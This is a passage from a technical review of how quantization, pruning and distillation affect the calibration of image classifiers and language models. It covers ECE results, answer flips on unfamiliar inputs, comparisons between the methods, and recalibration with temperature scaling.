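Results with SDPO were similar. The fix lowered Qwen3's ECE from 29.8% to 13.3% on the tool tasks. On chemistry, ECE fell only from 15.7% to 14.1%, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. RLCR, a reinforcement learning method that penalises poor calibration, had a similar ECE of 14.3% on chemistry, but its accuracy was only 65.8%.

One limit of the fix is that it uses the same target for every answer to a question. A student that gets a question right in five of eight attempts learns to state 62.5% confidence after every attempt, right or wrong. It can learn which questions are hard for it, but the target doesn't directly help it tell when an attempt is wrong. The method also needs a way to check answers. When Zhang and colleagues instead counted how often the student agreed with the informed teacher, Qwen3's ECE with SDFT was only slightly higher, at 27.1% on chemistry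 and 24.0% on the tool tasks.

The choice of target also mattered in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), in which Qwen3-14B learned to state confidence from three sources. These were a probe (a small model that estimates the chance of being right from the network's internal activations), how often repeated answers agreed, and the model's own stated confidence. Training on its own stated confidence changed little, since distillation does not correct confidence by itself if the target repeats the original error. Among questions in the third quarter of the range from least to most overconfident, the average distance from the probe's estimate was 0.59 after this training and 0.58 without it.

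### Other evidence from language models

Even a teacher with good probabilities may fail to correct a student that is already too confident. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, found that the usual training method weakens updates to tokens that the student already considers very likely. When the student samples a token with probability $q$ and the teacher gives it probability $p$, the change to that token's logit is proportional to

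$$(1-q)\log\frac{p}{q}$$

If the student gives a token 50% and the teacher gives it 30%, the correction is −0.26. If the student gives it 99% and the teacher 60%, the ratio of the two probabilities is almost the same, but the correction is only −0.005, about 50 times weaker. Cao and colleagues propose matching the two probabilities directly, which restores much of the signal lost where the student is most confident. Their finding may help explain why overconfidence persists, separately from any extra information the teacher has.

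Some students are better calibrated than their teachers. In *DecisionRank* (2026), language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned from teachers with 27 and 31 billion to judge which of two documents is more relevant to a search. Every student had lower ECE and higher accuracy than its teacher on both benchmarks, TREC DL and BRIGHT, although the training had no separate goal for calibration. These results do not contradict those for image classifiers, because the problem there was that the student was less accurate than its teacher.

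Distillation can also deliberately train a student to be cautious. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) has a smaller model write its reasoning with estimates of how reliable that reasoning is, then select what to include in its final answer. A stronger teacher supervises every step through on-policy distillation. The teacher assesses the reliability of the student's own text, so the training signal can include doubt as well as correct answers.

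### Distilled reasoning models

Developers often train smaller models on the long chains of thought that reasoning models write before answering. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with an 8-billion-parameter student based on Qwen3. They measured how decisive the wording sounded and how concentrated the token probabilities were. Neither is the probability that an answer is right, so the results do not give an expected calibration error (ECE).

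The student was less accurate than DeepSeek-R1 on two difficult question sets, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, but its wording was more decisive and its token probabilities were more concentrated. In the main results, it answered only 6% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions correctly, yet its wording scored 0.68 for decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. In this respect, the student resembles the image classifiers that kept their teacher's confidence without its accuracy.

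The student's high token confidence relative to DeepSeek-R1 may, however, come from its size or base network rather than from distillation. Gani and colleagues also compared the student with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from the same base network that had not learned from DeepSeek-R1. The student's wording was more decisive than Qwen3-8B's, but its token probabilities were less concentrated. Their copy of DeepSeek-R1 was also quantized, which may have changed its confidence.

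Two other models changed differently after training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They wrote with more hesitation and self-correction but were no less confident internally. On SuperGPQA, Qwen2.5-7B's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while a measure of its internal confidence rose slightly from 0.91 to 0.93. Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. A student can evidently adopt its teacher's cautious style without becoming less certain, so the wording of its reasoning does not reliably indicate its calibration.

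### Tasks with many steps

A student that inherits its teacher's confidence can be very overconfident when it works as an agent on many-step tasks, even if it is only slightly less accurate at each step. Suppose the teacher gets each step right 99% of the time and the student 97%, and one mistake ruins the task. If errors are independent, the teacher completes 90% of ten-step tasks and the student 74%. Over 50 steps, the figures are 61% and 22%. A confidence estimate that was correct for the teacher would be about 17 points too high for the student on the shorter tasks and 39 points too high on the longer ones.

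Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, call this kind of error the calibration-transfer gap. They start with an estimator $\hat{R}$ that predicts the chance of success from everything that has happened so far in a task. It is calibrated for tasks that the teacher carries out. The gap is its largest error when the student carries them out:

$$\Delta = \sup_c \left| P(\text{success} \mid \hat{R} = c) - c \right|$$

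where $c$ runs over the estimator's possible values.

They give two reasons why the gap can grow. The student's small departures from the teacher's behaviour add up, so it reaches situations the teacher rarely or never encountered. The student is also less able to recover from situations the teacher could handle, which makes the estimate too optimistic. On-policy distillation might reduce the gap because the student trains on situations it creates itself. But Lin and colleagues, whose review has a core of 120 papers, found no study that measured whether confidence in completing a whole task stays calibrated when a distilled student carries it out.

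## Is confidence damaged more on unusual and difficult inputs?

Compression changes more answers on difficult and unfamiliar inputs than on ordinary ones, but existing studies don't show that it adds more overconfidence on those inputs. Pruned image classifiers stayed about as well calibrated as their originals on corrupted images. Quantizing one small decision model slightly improved its calibration on unfamiliar questions. There is too little evidence to say whether distillation adds more overconfidence on such inputs.

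An input can be unusual in three ways. The original model may have been unsure about it, it may come from a domain absent from training, or it may be a familiar input with added noise, such as typing errors. The three often overlap because models tend to be unsure about unfamiliar or noisy inputs.

Uncompressed models also tend to be worse calibrated on such inputs, so a fair test has to compare the changes that compression causes:

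$$\text{extra damage} = (\text{ECE}_{\text{compressed}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{original}})_{\text{unusual}} - (\text{ECE}_{\text{compressed}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{original}})_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Suppose the original model has an ECE of 5% on ordinary inputs and 15% on unusual ones, and the compressed model has 7% and 17%. Compression added two percentage points in both cases, so it did no extra damage on unusual inputs, even though the compressed model is much worse calibrated on them than on ordinary ones.

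### Inputs on which the original was unsure

Proskurina and colleagues sorted BLOOM and OPT models' answers on HellaSwag by how confident the models were before quantization. They found that 4-bit quantization changed confidence most on the answers the models had been unsure about.

The softmax would produce much of this pattern even if quantization disturbed every margin equally. With two options, a small change $\Delta m$ in the margin changes a probability $p$ by about

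$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta m$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 at 60% confidence and 0.01 at 99%. If the margin grows by 0.5, a probability of 60% rises to 71%, but one of 99% rises only to 99.4%. A larger shift in confidence therefore doesn't mean that quantization did more damage to the scores.

Proskurina and colleagues averaged the size of the shifts without their direction, so their analysis can't show whether the uncertain answers became overconfident. The earlier account of noise on small margins suggests they would. In the extreme case, a calibrated model gives two options 50% each, so any change in the margin raises confidence. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises confidence to about 67% on average, but the answer is still right only half the time. The same noise would lower a confidence of 99% by less than a point on average.

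The evidence on changed answers is clearer. As mentioned earlier, 23.4% of answers flipped in Laya's least confident fifth of items and 2.6% in its most confident fifth. Khan and Tiwari also measured how well the original margin alone predicts which answers flip. With 6-bit rounding, a flipped item had a smaller original margin than an unflipped one 98% of the time (an AUROC of 0.98). The AUROC was 0.91 at 4 bits, 0.78 at 3 bits and 0.72 after removing a quarter of the attention heads.

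Small margins thus explain nearly all the flips under mild compression, but a smaller share under harsh compression. They can't explain the flips in the most confident fifth, where noise of the size measured at 4 bits would almost never exceed the margin. Those flips probably come from the harsher methods or from occasional large errors.

Khan and Tiwari point out that a system that already sends low-confidence answers to a person would show users few of the changed answers. However, they sorted the items by the original model's confidence, and a system in use would normally have only the compressed model's. Noise can turn a near-tie into a fairly confident answer, so more of the changed answers could reach users than Khan and Tiwari's figures suggest.

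Earlier work on image classifiers showed that compression affects some inputs much more than others. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that networks with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but diverged on a small subset of images. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) asks whether disagreement between quantized copies of a model could be a useful warning that its answer is wrong.

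Khan and Tiwari found that 11.5% of Laya's wrong answers flipped, compared with 1.7% of its right ones. Laya got 13% of the synthetic items wrong, but as a rough estimate from these averages, about half of the answers that flipped were wrong. Disagreement would therefore be a useful warning on these items, although it would miss most of the errors.

### Questions from a new domain

Khan and Tiwari's 800 public benchmark questions are very different from the synthetic cases Laya was trained on. Laya answered 36.8% of them correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

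In the table, flips on familiar items cover the 1,221 synthetic items with the same kinds of options as in training. ECE on synthetic items also covers the 273 items with new options.

| Compression | Flips, familiar items | Flips, public questions | ECE, synthetic items | ECE, public questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| 4-bit rounding, groups of 32 | 4.3% | 21.4% | 5.0% | 17.6% |
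| Top 4 layers deleted | 0.5% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| Top 6 layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% | 39.2% | 7.5% |
| Top 8 layers deleted | 2.5% | 24.2% | 55.5% | 10.7% |
| 4 of 16 attention heads removed | 27.6% | 56.8% | 13.4% | 5.0% |

In all 35 configurations that Khan and Tiwari compared, the flip rate was at least as high on the public questions as on familiar items. Even running the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers usually treat as harmless, changed 2.2% of answers to the public questions and 0.2% of answers to the familiar ones.

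New option names alone had a less consistent effect. On the 273 synthetic items with options new to Laya, 4-bit rounding changed 10.6% of answers, but deleting the top six layers changed none. Laya's margins on these items were nearly as wide as on familiar ones, whereas its median margin on the public questions was only 0.7.

The small margins are enough to explain the extra flips, and there is no sign that rounding also disturbs the scores more on unfamiliar questions. The straight line that Khan and Tiwari fitted to the synthetic items allows a rough check. At 4 bits, it turns a margin of 0.7 into about 0.28, with a scatter of 1.30, so an answer with that margin should flip about 42% of the time. Half of the public questions have margins below 0.7 and should flip even more often. That half alone should produce flips on about 21% of all the questions, close to the actual total of 21.4%.

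These flips did little harm to accuracy overall. Of the 171 answers that 4-bit rounding changed, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and 71 from one wrong answer to another. A changed answer was also a much weaker sign of error than on the synthetic items. The original model was wrong on 70% of the questions where the answer changed, compared with 63% of all the public questions.

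Calibration followed a different pattern from the flips. On the public questions, the original Laya had an average confidence of 56.8% and was 20 points overconfident. Deleting the top layers lowered its confidence, which offset this overconfidence. On the synthetic items, the same deletion had made the model severely underconfident.

With four layers deleted, ECE on the public questions was 3.1%, about as low as sampling error allows with 800 questions. Deleting more layers made the model underconfident. With eight deleted, its average confidence was 27% and its accuracy was 37%, so it was 10 points underconfident, whereas the original model was 20 points overconfident. Its ECE was still about half the original's.

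By the formula above, deleting six layers damaged calibration 46 points less on the public questions than on the synthetic items, although it changed ten times as large a share of the answers. Calibration can therefore improve even when many answers change, but this depends on the original model's calibration error. If Laya had been underconfident on the public questions, deleting layers would have made its calibration worse.

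Rounding to 4 bits slightly lowered ECE on both groups, and the extra damage was −1.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Given the ECE of 17.6%, average confidence on the public questions must have fallen to 53.9% or less. This is surprising because noise alone should have raised confidence on the many near-ties. The downward shift in margins that Khan and Tiwari measured at 4 bits may have outweighed that effect. These results show that unstable answers don't always mean worse calibration, but they come from a single model with accuracy not far above chance, so they can't show how often the two occur together.

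### Typing errors and other noise in text

Ayadi and colleagues tested quantized language models on trivia questions with 15 kinds of small changes. Nine kinds alter characters, for example by hitting a neighbouring key, swapping two letters or inserting an emoji. Six alter words, for example by repeating a word, adding "lol" or translating a word into another language. They made 4 or 16 changes of one kind to each question.

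The table gives the original models' results, averaged over the 15 kinds. Each cell shows accuracy, then the AUROC of entropy, which the study uses to measure discrimination.

| Llama model, 16 bits | No changes | 4 changes | 16 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 33.8% / 0.683 | 19.2% / 0.636 | 7.8% / 0.578 |
| 3 billion | 54.9% / 0.722 | 38.4% / 0.689 | 18.9% / 0.608 |
| 8 billion | 69.1% / 0.715 | 51.9% / 0.691 | 28.3% / 0.640 |
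| 70 billion | 72.8% / 0.503 | 70.6% / 0.557 | 50.3% / 0.595 |

Even without quantization, noise made the three smaller models worse at separating right from wrong answers. Ayadi and colleagues then compared the 8-billion-parameter model with five 4-bit versions. The versions' accuracy stayed close to the original's, and the GPTQ, AWQ and HQQ versions separated right from wrong answers better than the original did. The researchers concluded that quantization can make models more robust to natural noise.

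The evidence for an actual improvement is weak. The comparison appears as plots without confidence intervals, and an AUROC computed from 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about 0.02. If the 15 kinds of noise were all applied to the same questions, they are not 15 independent tests. 4-bit models also often matched or beat their originals on unchanged questions, so any advantage may be unrelated to the noise.

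The heavier setting also goes well beyond a few typing errors. Its word-level changes affect every word in questions with fewer than 16 words, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost more than half its accuracy on average. The lighter setting is more relevant to ordinary use.

These results are still reassuring about discrimination, since a large loss in the 4-bit versions would probably have been visible in the plots. They provide little evidence about overconfidence, because a model could become 20 points more confident in every answer without changing its AUROC, and the comparison of the five 4-bit versions did not include ECE.

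### Corrupted images

In the most direct test of calibration under noise, Mitra and colleagues measured the ECE of their pruned image classifiers on CIFAR-10-C. This dataset applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and digital distortion, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity.

At every level of corruption, the pruned networks had an ECE similar to or lower than that of the unpruned ones, even at pruning ratios up to 70%. At the highest severity, corruption cut accuracy from over 90% to under 55% and raised ECE by more than 400%, with or without pruning. A developer who tested only the pruned network could easily blame pruning for the damage.

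Removing many filters or channels raised ECE slightly above the original model's on clean images but not on corrupted ones, so there is no sign that pruning harms calibration more on corrupted images. As before, the extra fine-tuning may have hidden some harm from pruning.

Pruning can still reduce accuracy on corrupted images. In Mitra and colleagues' tests, one network, ResNet-164, began to lose accuracy on these images when pruning had removed about 60% of its channels. They also report that Hooker and colleagues found a significant drop in accuracy at high pruning ratios.

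*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* shows that the effect of quantization depends on how an image is unusual. The study covers ten models that match images with text, including CLIP, and 16 ways of quantizing them. With 8-bit weights and activations, robustness to noise, blur and simulated weather improved by an average of 8.9% in relative terms. Accuracy on drawings, artistic renderings and unusually hard photographs fell slightly.

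The researchers attribute both results to the loss of fine detail. Rounding hides features that vary by less than about one rounding step. Much of the noise in an image affects those features, so a quantized model is less sensitive to it. But the model may need fine detail to recognise an object in an unfamiliar style.

The loss was larger for animals in unexpected surroundings. The study measures the gap in accuracy between usual and unexpected surroundings as a share of accuracy in the usual ones. Simple quantization widened this gap by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. For example, a model that is 80% accurate in usual surroundings and 60% accurate in unexpected ones has a gap of 25%. If the gap widened by 12.5 points to 37.5% and accuracy in usual surroundings stayed at 80%, accuracy in unexpected ones would fall to 50%.

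If confidence fell less than accuracy on such images, the model would become more overconfident where it makes more mistakes. But the study measured ECE only on ordinary images, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

### Images that belong to none of the classes

A classifier trained on animals and vehicles has no correct label for a photograph of a house number. Calibration in the usual sense doesn't apply, but the classifier's confidence should be lower than on familiar images. Researchers measure this with another AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one.

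*On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks* (Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues, 2022) compared eight pruning methods on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Seven methods roughly preserved the network's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones, which were house numbers and objects from CIFAR-100. The exception was Edge-popup, which chooses which weights to keep but doesn't train them.

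The goal used to select which weights to keep can matter more than the pruning itself. Ayle and colleagues used Edge-popup to remove half the weights of a trained network. When they selected weights for accuracy on noisy images, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 66.2% to 70.0%, but the AUROC for recognising house numbers as unfamiliar fell from 0.90 to 0.78. When they instead selected weights that made the network unsure about unfamiliar images, that AUROC rose to 0.997, while accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly to 64.5%. Handling noise and recognising unfamiliar images are separate abilities, so a test of one doesn't measure the other.

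*Average of Pruning* (2023) also reports that pruning helps networks recognise unfamiliar images, and that lottery tickets did better than networks pruned during training. For quantization, *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* found small but statistically significant improvements in some models, though models that lost accuracy usually also became worse at recognising unfamiliar images.

### Distilled students

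A student learns to imitate its teacher on the training inputs, so it may copy the teacher less well on other inputs. Khan and Tiwari tested this by deleting Laya's top 12 layers and training the remaining 16 to reproduce the full model's probabilities on its original training cases. This distillation reduced the shortened model's disagreement with the full one from 44% to 9% on familiar items, but only from 62% to 45% on the public questions, which came from a new domain.

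As with the other methods, disagreement doesn't show whether the student is overconfident. *ShiftKD* (2023), a benchmark of distilled image classifiers on data unlike their training data, found only a weak correlation between accuracy and ECE, so a student's accuracy on such data is a poor guide to its calibration. Mishra and colleagues report that their students, which learned from altered images such as mixup blends, also performed well on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. However, training on altered images could improve robustness even without a teacher.

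Distillation is perhaps the most plausible cause of extra overconfidence on unusual inputs. The distilled image classifiers in the previous section kept their teachers' confidence even when they were less accurate, so a student whose accuracy falls further behind its teacher's in a new domain could become more overconfident there. Testing this would require measuring the accuracy and average confidence of both teacher and student on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

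## Which of the three methods harms calibration least?

Without retraining, quantization usually harms calibration less than pruning does at the same file size. Distillation is harder to rank because few studies have compared a distilled model's calibration with that of quantized and pruned versions of the same original. The evidence for quantization is also narrow, coming mainly from one small decision model and from language-model studies that measured discrimination but not ECE.

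### Early comparisons

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, applied all three methods to BERT, a 12-layer language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They measured fidelity, not calibration. Their score, probability loyalty, compares the original's probabilities $p$ with the compressed model's $q$:

$$L = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

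A score of 100% means that the probabilities are identical.

| Version | Accuracy | Same answer as original | Probability loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit post-training quantization | 80.7% | 89.6% | 80.8% |
| 45% of attention heads removed | 80.9% | 87.8% | 85.5% |
| Distilled into 6 layers | 81.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Quantized, then trained on labels | 82.9% | 89.7% | 84.8% |
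| Pruned, then trained on labels | 83.2% | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| Quantized, with distillation | 84.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| Pruned, with distillation | 84.2% | 93.3% | 93.0% |

The quantized model kept about as many of the original's answers as the distilled one but changed the probabilities more. Xu and colleagues point out that distillation has an advantage here because its training loss is itself a KL divergence from the original. The last four rows are more informative because they show that what the model was trained on after compression mattered more than the compression method. Further training on labels improved accuracy but had little effect on loyalty, whereas training on the original's probabilities raised loyalty to at least 93% for both the quantized and the pruned model.

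Misra, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression*, measured ECE and concluded that pruning harms calibration while quantization does not. But they pruned ResNet-50 and quantized two small vision transformers, DeiT-T and Swin-T, so the difference could come from the method, the network or both.

The study also used an unusual setting, adapting each network to new image datasets with visual prompts. A visual prompt is a border of pixels added to every image. Training adjusts these pixels while the network's weights stay fixed. A table matches the network's ImageNet classes to the new task's classes, so the score for "Egyptian cat" might serve as the score for another breed.

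The pruned versions of ResNet-50 had a higher ECE than the unpruned network on all eight datasets, and the size of the increase depended on the pruning method. Lottery tickets did best, with an ECE of around 10% on most datasets but over 20% on pet breeds. Networks trained with AC/DC, which alternates between dense and sparse phases, were usually worse, and those trained with RigL were usually worse still. The quantized transformers had an ECE equal to or lower than that of their originals, even with 2-bit weights and activations.

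Misra and colleagues traced the difference to confidence on wrong answers. As precision fell, the transformers became less accurate but spread their probability more evenly when they were wrong. The lottery tickets were at least as confident in their wrong answers as the unpruned network. Poorly matched classes may have contributed, since the sparse network often paired a new class with an unrelated ImageNet class. But the 2-bit DeiT-T made similar mismatches without a rise in ECE.

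These results are weak evidence about how a compressed network behaves on the task it was trained for, because the prompt learns from the new dataset after compression and also affects confidence. Quantization also involved retraining the transformers with a teacher model, and the 4-bit versions were more accurate on ImageNet than the originals. By contrast, the trained classifiers that Mitra and colleagues pruned and fine-tuned stayed about as well calibrated as before on their own task.

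### Rounding and layer deletion at the same size

Khan and Tiwari made a more direct comparison using Laya, the small decision model, which takes up 804 MiB in its original form. For each of several size limits, they looked for the version that changed the fewest of the original's answers across all 2,294 synthetic items and public questions.

| Size limit | Rounding only | Layer deletion only | Both |
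|---|---|---|---|
| 700 MiB | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 600 MiB | 1.5% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| 500 MiB | 1.5% | 58.3% | 2.5% |
| 450 MiB | 3.1% | none fits | 2.5% |
| 400 MiB | 5.1% | none fits | 4.3% |

To fit within 600 MiB, the best rounded version uses 8-bit weights and takes up 477 MiB, while layer deletion has to remove nine of the 28 layers. On the synthetic items, 8-bit rounding barely changed ECE, whereas deleting eight or ten layers raised it by at least 50 points, so deleting nine would presumably raise it by a similar amount.

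Below 500 MiB, combining pruning and quantization worked best. Deleting four layers and rounding the rest to 8 bits produced a 406 MiB file with an ECE 0.1 points below the original's. Deleting six layers instead saved another 23 MiB but raised ECE by 33 points, although it changed hardly any more answers on the synthetic items.

This comparison favours quantization in one respect, because heavily pruned models are normally retrained and these were not. Khan and Tiwari also chose by hand which versions to test, so there may be a better way to delete layers.

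### Zeroing weights in language models

Ayadi and colleagues used SparseGPT and Wanda to prune the same four Llama models they had quantized. They removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the weights, or used the 2:4 pattern, which keeps two weights in every block of four so that suitable hardware can skip the others. Accuracy and reliability both fell as sparsity rose. At low sparsity the models stayed close to their originals, but the savings were far smaller than with 4-bit quantization. Models with half their weights removed were noticeably less reliable, though the drop was smaller for larger models, much as with 3-bit quantization.

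These results are based on the same reliability measures as the quantization results, so they also mainly concern discrimination. Ayadi and colleagues present them as curves without numbers for each model, so it is hard to say how large the gap between pruning and quantization was.

A rough calculation shows why pruning costs more for the space it saves. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and pruning removes every weight between $-t$ and $t$. The typical error, as a share of the typical weight, is

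$$\sqrt{\int_{-t}^{t} x^2\,\varphi(x)\,dx}$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Removing half the weights ($t \approx 0.67$) gives an error of 27%, and removing 30% gives 12%. In the Qwen3 models described earlier, simple rounding caused an error of 26% at 3 bits and 11% at 4 bits. Yet a 16-bit model that has lost half its weights still needs 8 bits per original weight, even before it records which ones remain. SparseGPT and Wanda choose weights more cleverly than this, so the real damage should be smaller.

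Laya fits the estimate fairly well. Setting 30% of its encoder weights to zero changed 7.6% of its answers on the synthetic items, while 4-bit rounding in small groups changed 5.5%. At 50% sparsity, 18.8% of answers changed, compared with 15.3% for 3-bit rounding. Neither 30% sparsity nor 4-bit rounding changed ECE by more than half a point, but ECE rose by 4.7 points at 50% sparsity and fell by 1.6 points at 3 bits. The model with 50% sparsity was probably underconfident, because its best-fitting temperature was 0.70.

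### Does distillation rescue a pruned model?

Khan and Tiwari made four students of Laya by deleting eight or twelve layers and retraining each for two passes through the original training cases. At each depth, they trained one student on the labels and another on the full model's probabilities. The distilled 16-layer student described earlier is one of these four. Accuracy and changed answers below are measured on the 1,221 familiar items, and ECE on all 1,494 synthetic items.

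| Layers deleted | Retraining | Accuracy | Answers changed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 87.6% | 2.5% | 55.5% |
| 8 | Labels | 89.6% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| 8 | Distillation | 88.5% | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| 12 | None | 54.6% | 44.0% | 34.8% |
| 12 | Labels | 88.1% | 9.7% | 27.4% |
| 12 | Distillation | 87.4% | 8.6% | 31.9% |

With 12 layers removed, distillation restored most of the answers but hardly improved ECE. With eight removed, it halved ECE but left more than twice as many answers changed as pruning alone did. Khan and Tiwari suspect that the 20-layer model was already a close copy of the original, and that training changed weights that didn't need to change.

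The distilled 16-layer student is about 86% accurate on the synthetic items, so its ECE of 31.9% means it must be mostly underconfident. This is odd for a student trained to match a model with an average confidence of 92%. Khan and Tiwari attribute it to the fact that neither kind of training adjusts the temperature. But a student that reproduced the full model's probabilities would also reproduce its confidence, so this one can't have matched them closely. Two passes may have been too few. Fitting a single temperature reduced the student's ECE to 1.9%.

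In its current form, the distilled student does worse than plain rounding to 8 bits. It takes up 523 MiB, slightly more than the 8-bit version, which changed only 0.5% of answers on the familiar items and kept its ECE at 5.9%. The gap was wider on the public questions, where the student changed 45.0% of answers and the 8-bit version changed 3.4%. The student does need far less computation because it has 12 fewer layers.

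### Does UniComp measure calibration?

*UniComp*, published in February 2026, covers pruning, quantization and distillation across more than 40 datasets and reports a reliability score for each method. The scores cover truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics, but they do not measure calibration, because none of them compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. *UniComp* uses the word "calibration" only to refer to the tuning sample.

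Truthfulness, the score that sounds closest to calibration, doesn't rank the methods on it, because a model can make more false statements and still be well calibrated if its confidence falls enough. The score covers misinformation, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit GPTQ kept 93% of the original's truthfulness score and SparseGPT at 50% sparsity kept 92%. Two distilled models, both called Minitron, kept 71% and 54%.

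### Why a fair ranking is hard

*UniComp* still shows how little the three methods have in common. The table gives its results for Llama-3.1-8B. SmoothQuant stores both weights and activations in 8 bits, and the Minitron model shown has half the original's layers.

| Version | MMLU accuracy | File size | Tokens per second | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | 15.0 GB | 41,498 | – |
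| GPTQ, 4-bit | 61.4% | 5.4 GB | 41,562 | 10 minutes |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 58.8% | 8.5 GB | 55,109 | 14 minutes |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 28.3% | 15.0 GB | 72,531 | 4 minutes |
| Minitron, half the layers | 60.9% | 8.5 GB | 78,606 | about 140 hours |

SmoothQuant and Minitron produce files of the same size, but the distilled Minitron model is over 40% faster. The 2:4 model is nearly as fast as the distilled one, but its file is no smaller than the original's. A developer who needs to save memory could therefore rank the methods differently from one who needs speed. Similarly, when Khan and Tiwari compared versions of Laya by computation instead of file size, all the best ones came from layer deletion, because rounding doesn't change the number of calculations.

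Distillation also trains a new model, which took an estimated 140 hours on a large cluster here, while GPTQ took ten minutes. If the student is better calibrated, the extra training may be the reason. Giving the quantized and pruned models the same training would be a fairer test, but then they would be partly distilled, like the best versions of BERT above. Minitron also combines methods, since its developers pruned the original model before distilling it.

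Techniques within one method can differ in their effect on calibration as much as the methods do. *XMerge* (2026) compares six ways of removing or merging layers in Llama-3-8B, all without retraining and with the same reduction in depth. ECE rose by 1 point with the best technique and by 11 with the worst, and all six versions were overconfident. A study that tested only one of these techniques could make pruning look nearly harmless or very damaging.

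The choice of measure can also change how the three methods rank, as it did for recalibration methods. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) adds that ECE mixes discrimination with how strongly a model favours one label, so two methods with the same ECE may have harmed the model in different ways.

Recalibrating the confidences can remove even a large gap in ECE. Laya had an ECE of 5.9% after 8-bit rounding and 52.0% with its top seven layers deleted. Khan and Tiwari then fitted a rising curve from confidence to accuracy for each version and tested it on items left out of the fit. ECE fell to 2.6% for the rounded model and 0.9% for the shortened one, a difference small enough to be chance. Both models were right on about 87% of the items, so the choice between them depends mostly on whether the developer can recalibrate and whether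 the new inputs resemble the ones used for the fit.

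## Does recalibration after compression restore reliable confidence?

Recalibration works well when compression has changed the scale of a model's confidence but not its answers. The clearest evidence comes from Laya with its top layers deleted, where scaling with a single temperature removed most of a very large calibration error. Recalibration can't restore answers that compression has changed, and a correction fitted on one kind of input can fail on another.

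### What one temperature can and can't repair

Suppose compression multiplies every logit by 0.24. The logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 0.48, 0.24, 0 and −0.24, and confidence falls from 64% to 35%. Temperature scaling with $T = 0.24$ restores the old logits exactly, so the compressed model regains the original's probabilities and therefore its calibration.

Now suppose compression also adds noise, and the logits become 0.36, 0.40, 0 and −0.20, so the second option overtakes the first. The same temperature raises confidence in the new answer from 31% to 47% but doesn't restore the old one. As in the earlier example of noise, a temperature can still lower average confidence to match the reduced accuracy. A model with many flipped answers may therefore look well calibrated after scaling and still be much less useful than the original.

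A single temperature also cannot undo a constant shift of the margins. If every margin falls by 1, restoring a margin that fell from 5 to 4 requires $T = 0.8$, while restoring one that fell from 2 to 1 requires $T = 0.5$. Deleting Laya's top four layers shifted its typical margins in roughly this way, and temperature scaling lowered its ECE only from 6.2% to 5.6%.

### Repairing a model with deleted layers

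Khan and Tiwari chose temperatures for compressed versions of Laya in two ways. The first used labelled items. For the second, they ran the original and compressed models on the same inputs, without using labels, and picked the temperature that brought the compressed model's probabilities closest to the original's, measured by KL divergence. This amounts to distillation with temperature as the only adjustable parameter.

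They tested each temperature on one of the nine synthetic sets after fitting it on the other eight. For the public benchmark questions, they used one fitted on all nine. In the table, $T$ is the average temperature fitted with labels, and the other columns give ECE in percent.

| Version | $T$ | Synthetic, unscaled | With labels | Without labels | Public, unscaled | With labels | Without labels |
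|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5.9 | – | – | 20.0 | – | – |
| Top 2 layers deleted | 1.21 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 14.5 | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| Top 4 layers deleted | 0.83 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Top 6 layers deleted | 0.24 | 39.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Top 8 layers deleted | 0.09 | 55.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| Top 10 layers deleted | 0.03 | 59.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
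| Top 12 layers deleted | 0.02 | 34.8 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Rounding to 4 bits, groups of 32 | 1.19 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 16.6 |
| Rounding to 3 bits, groups of 32 | 1.14 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 19.3 | 16.5 | 15.2 |
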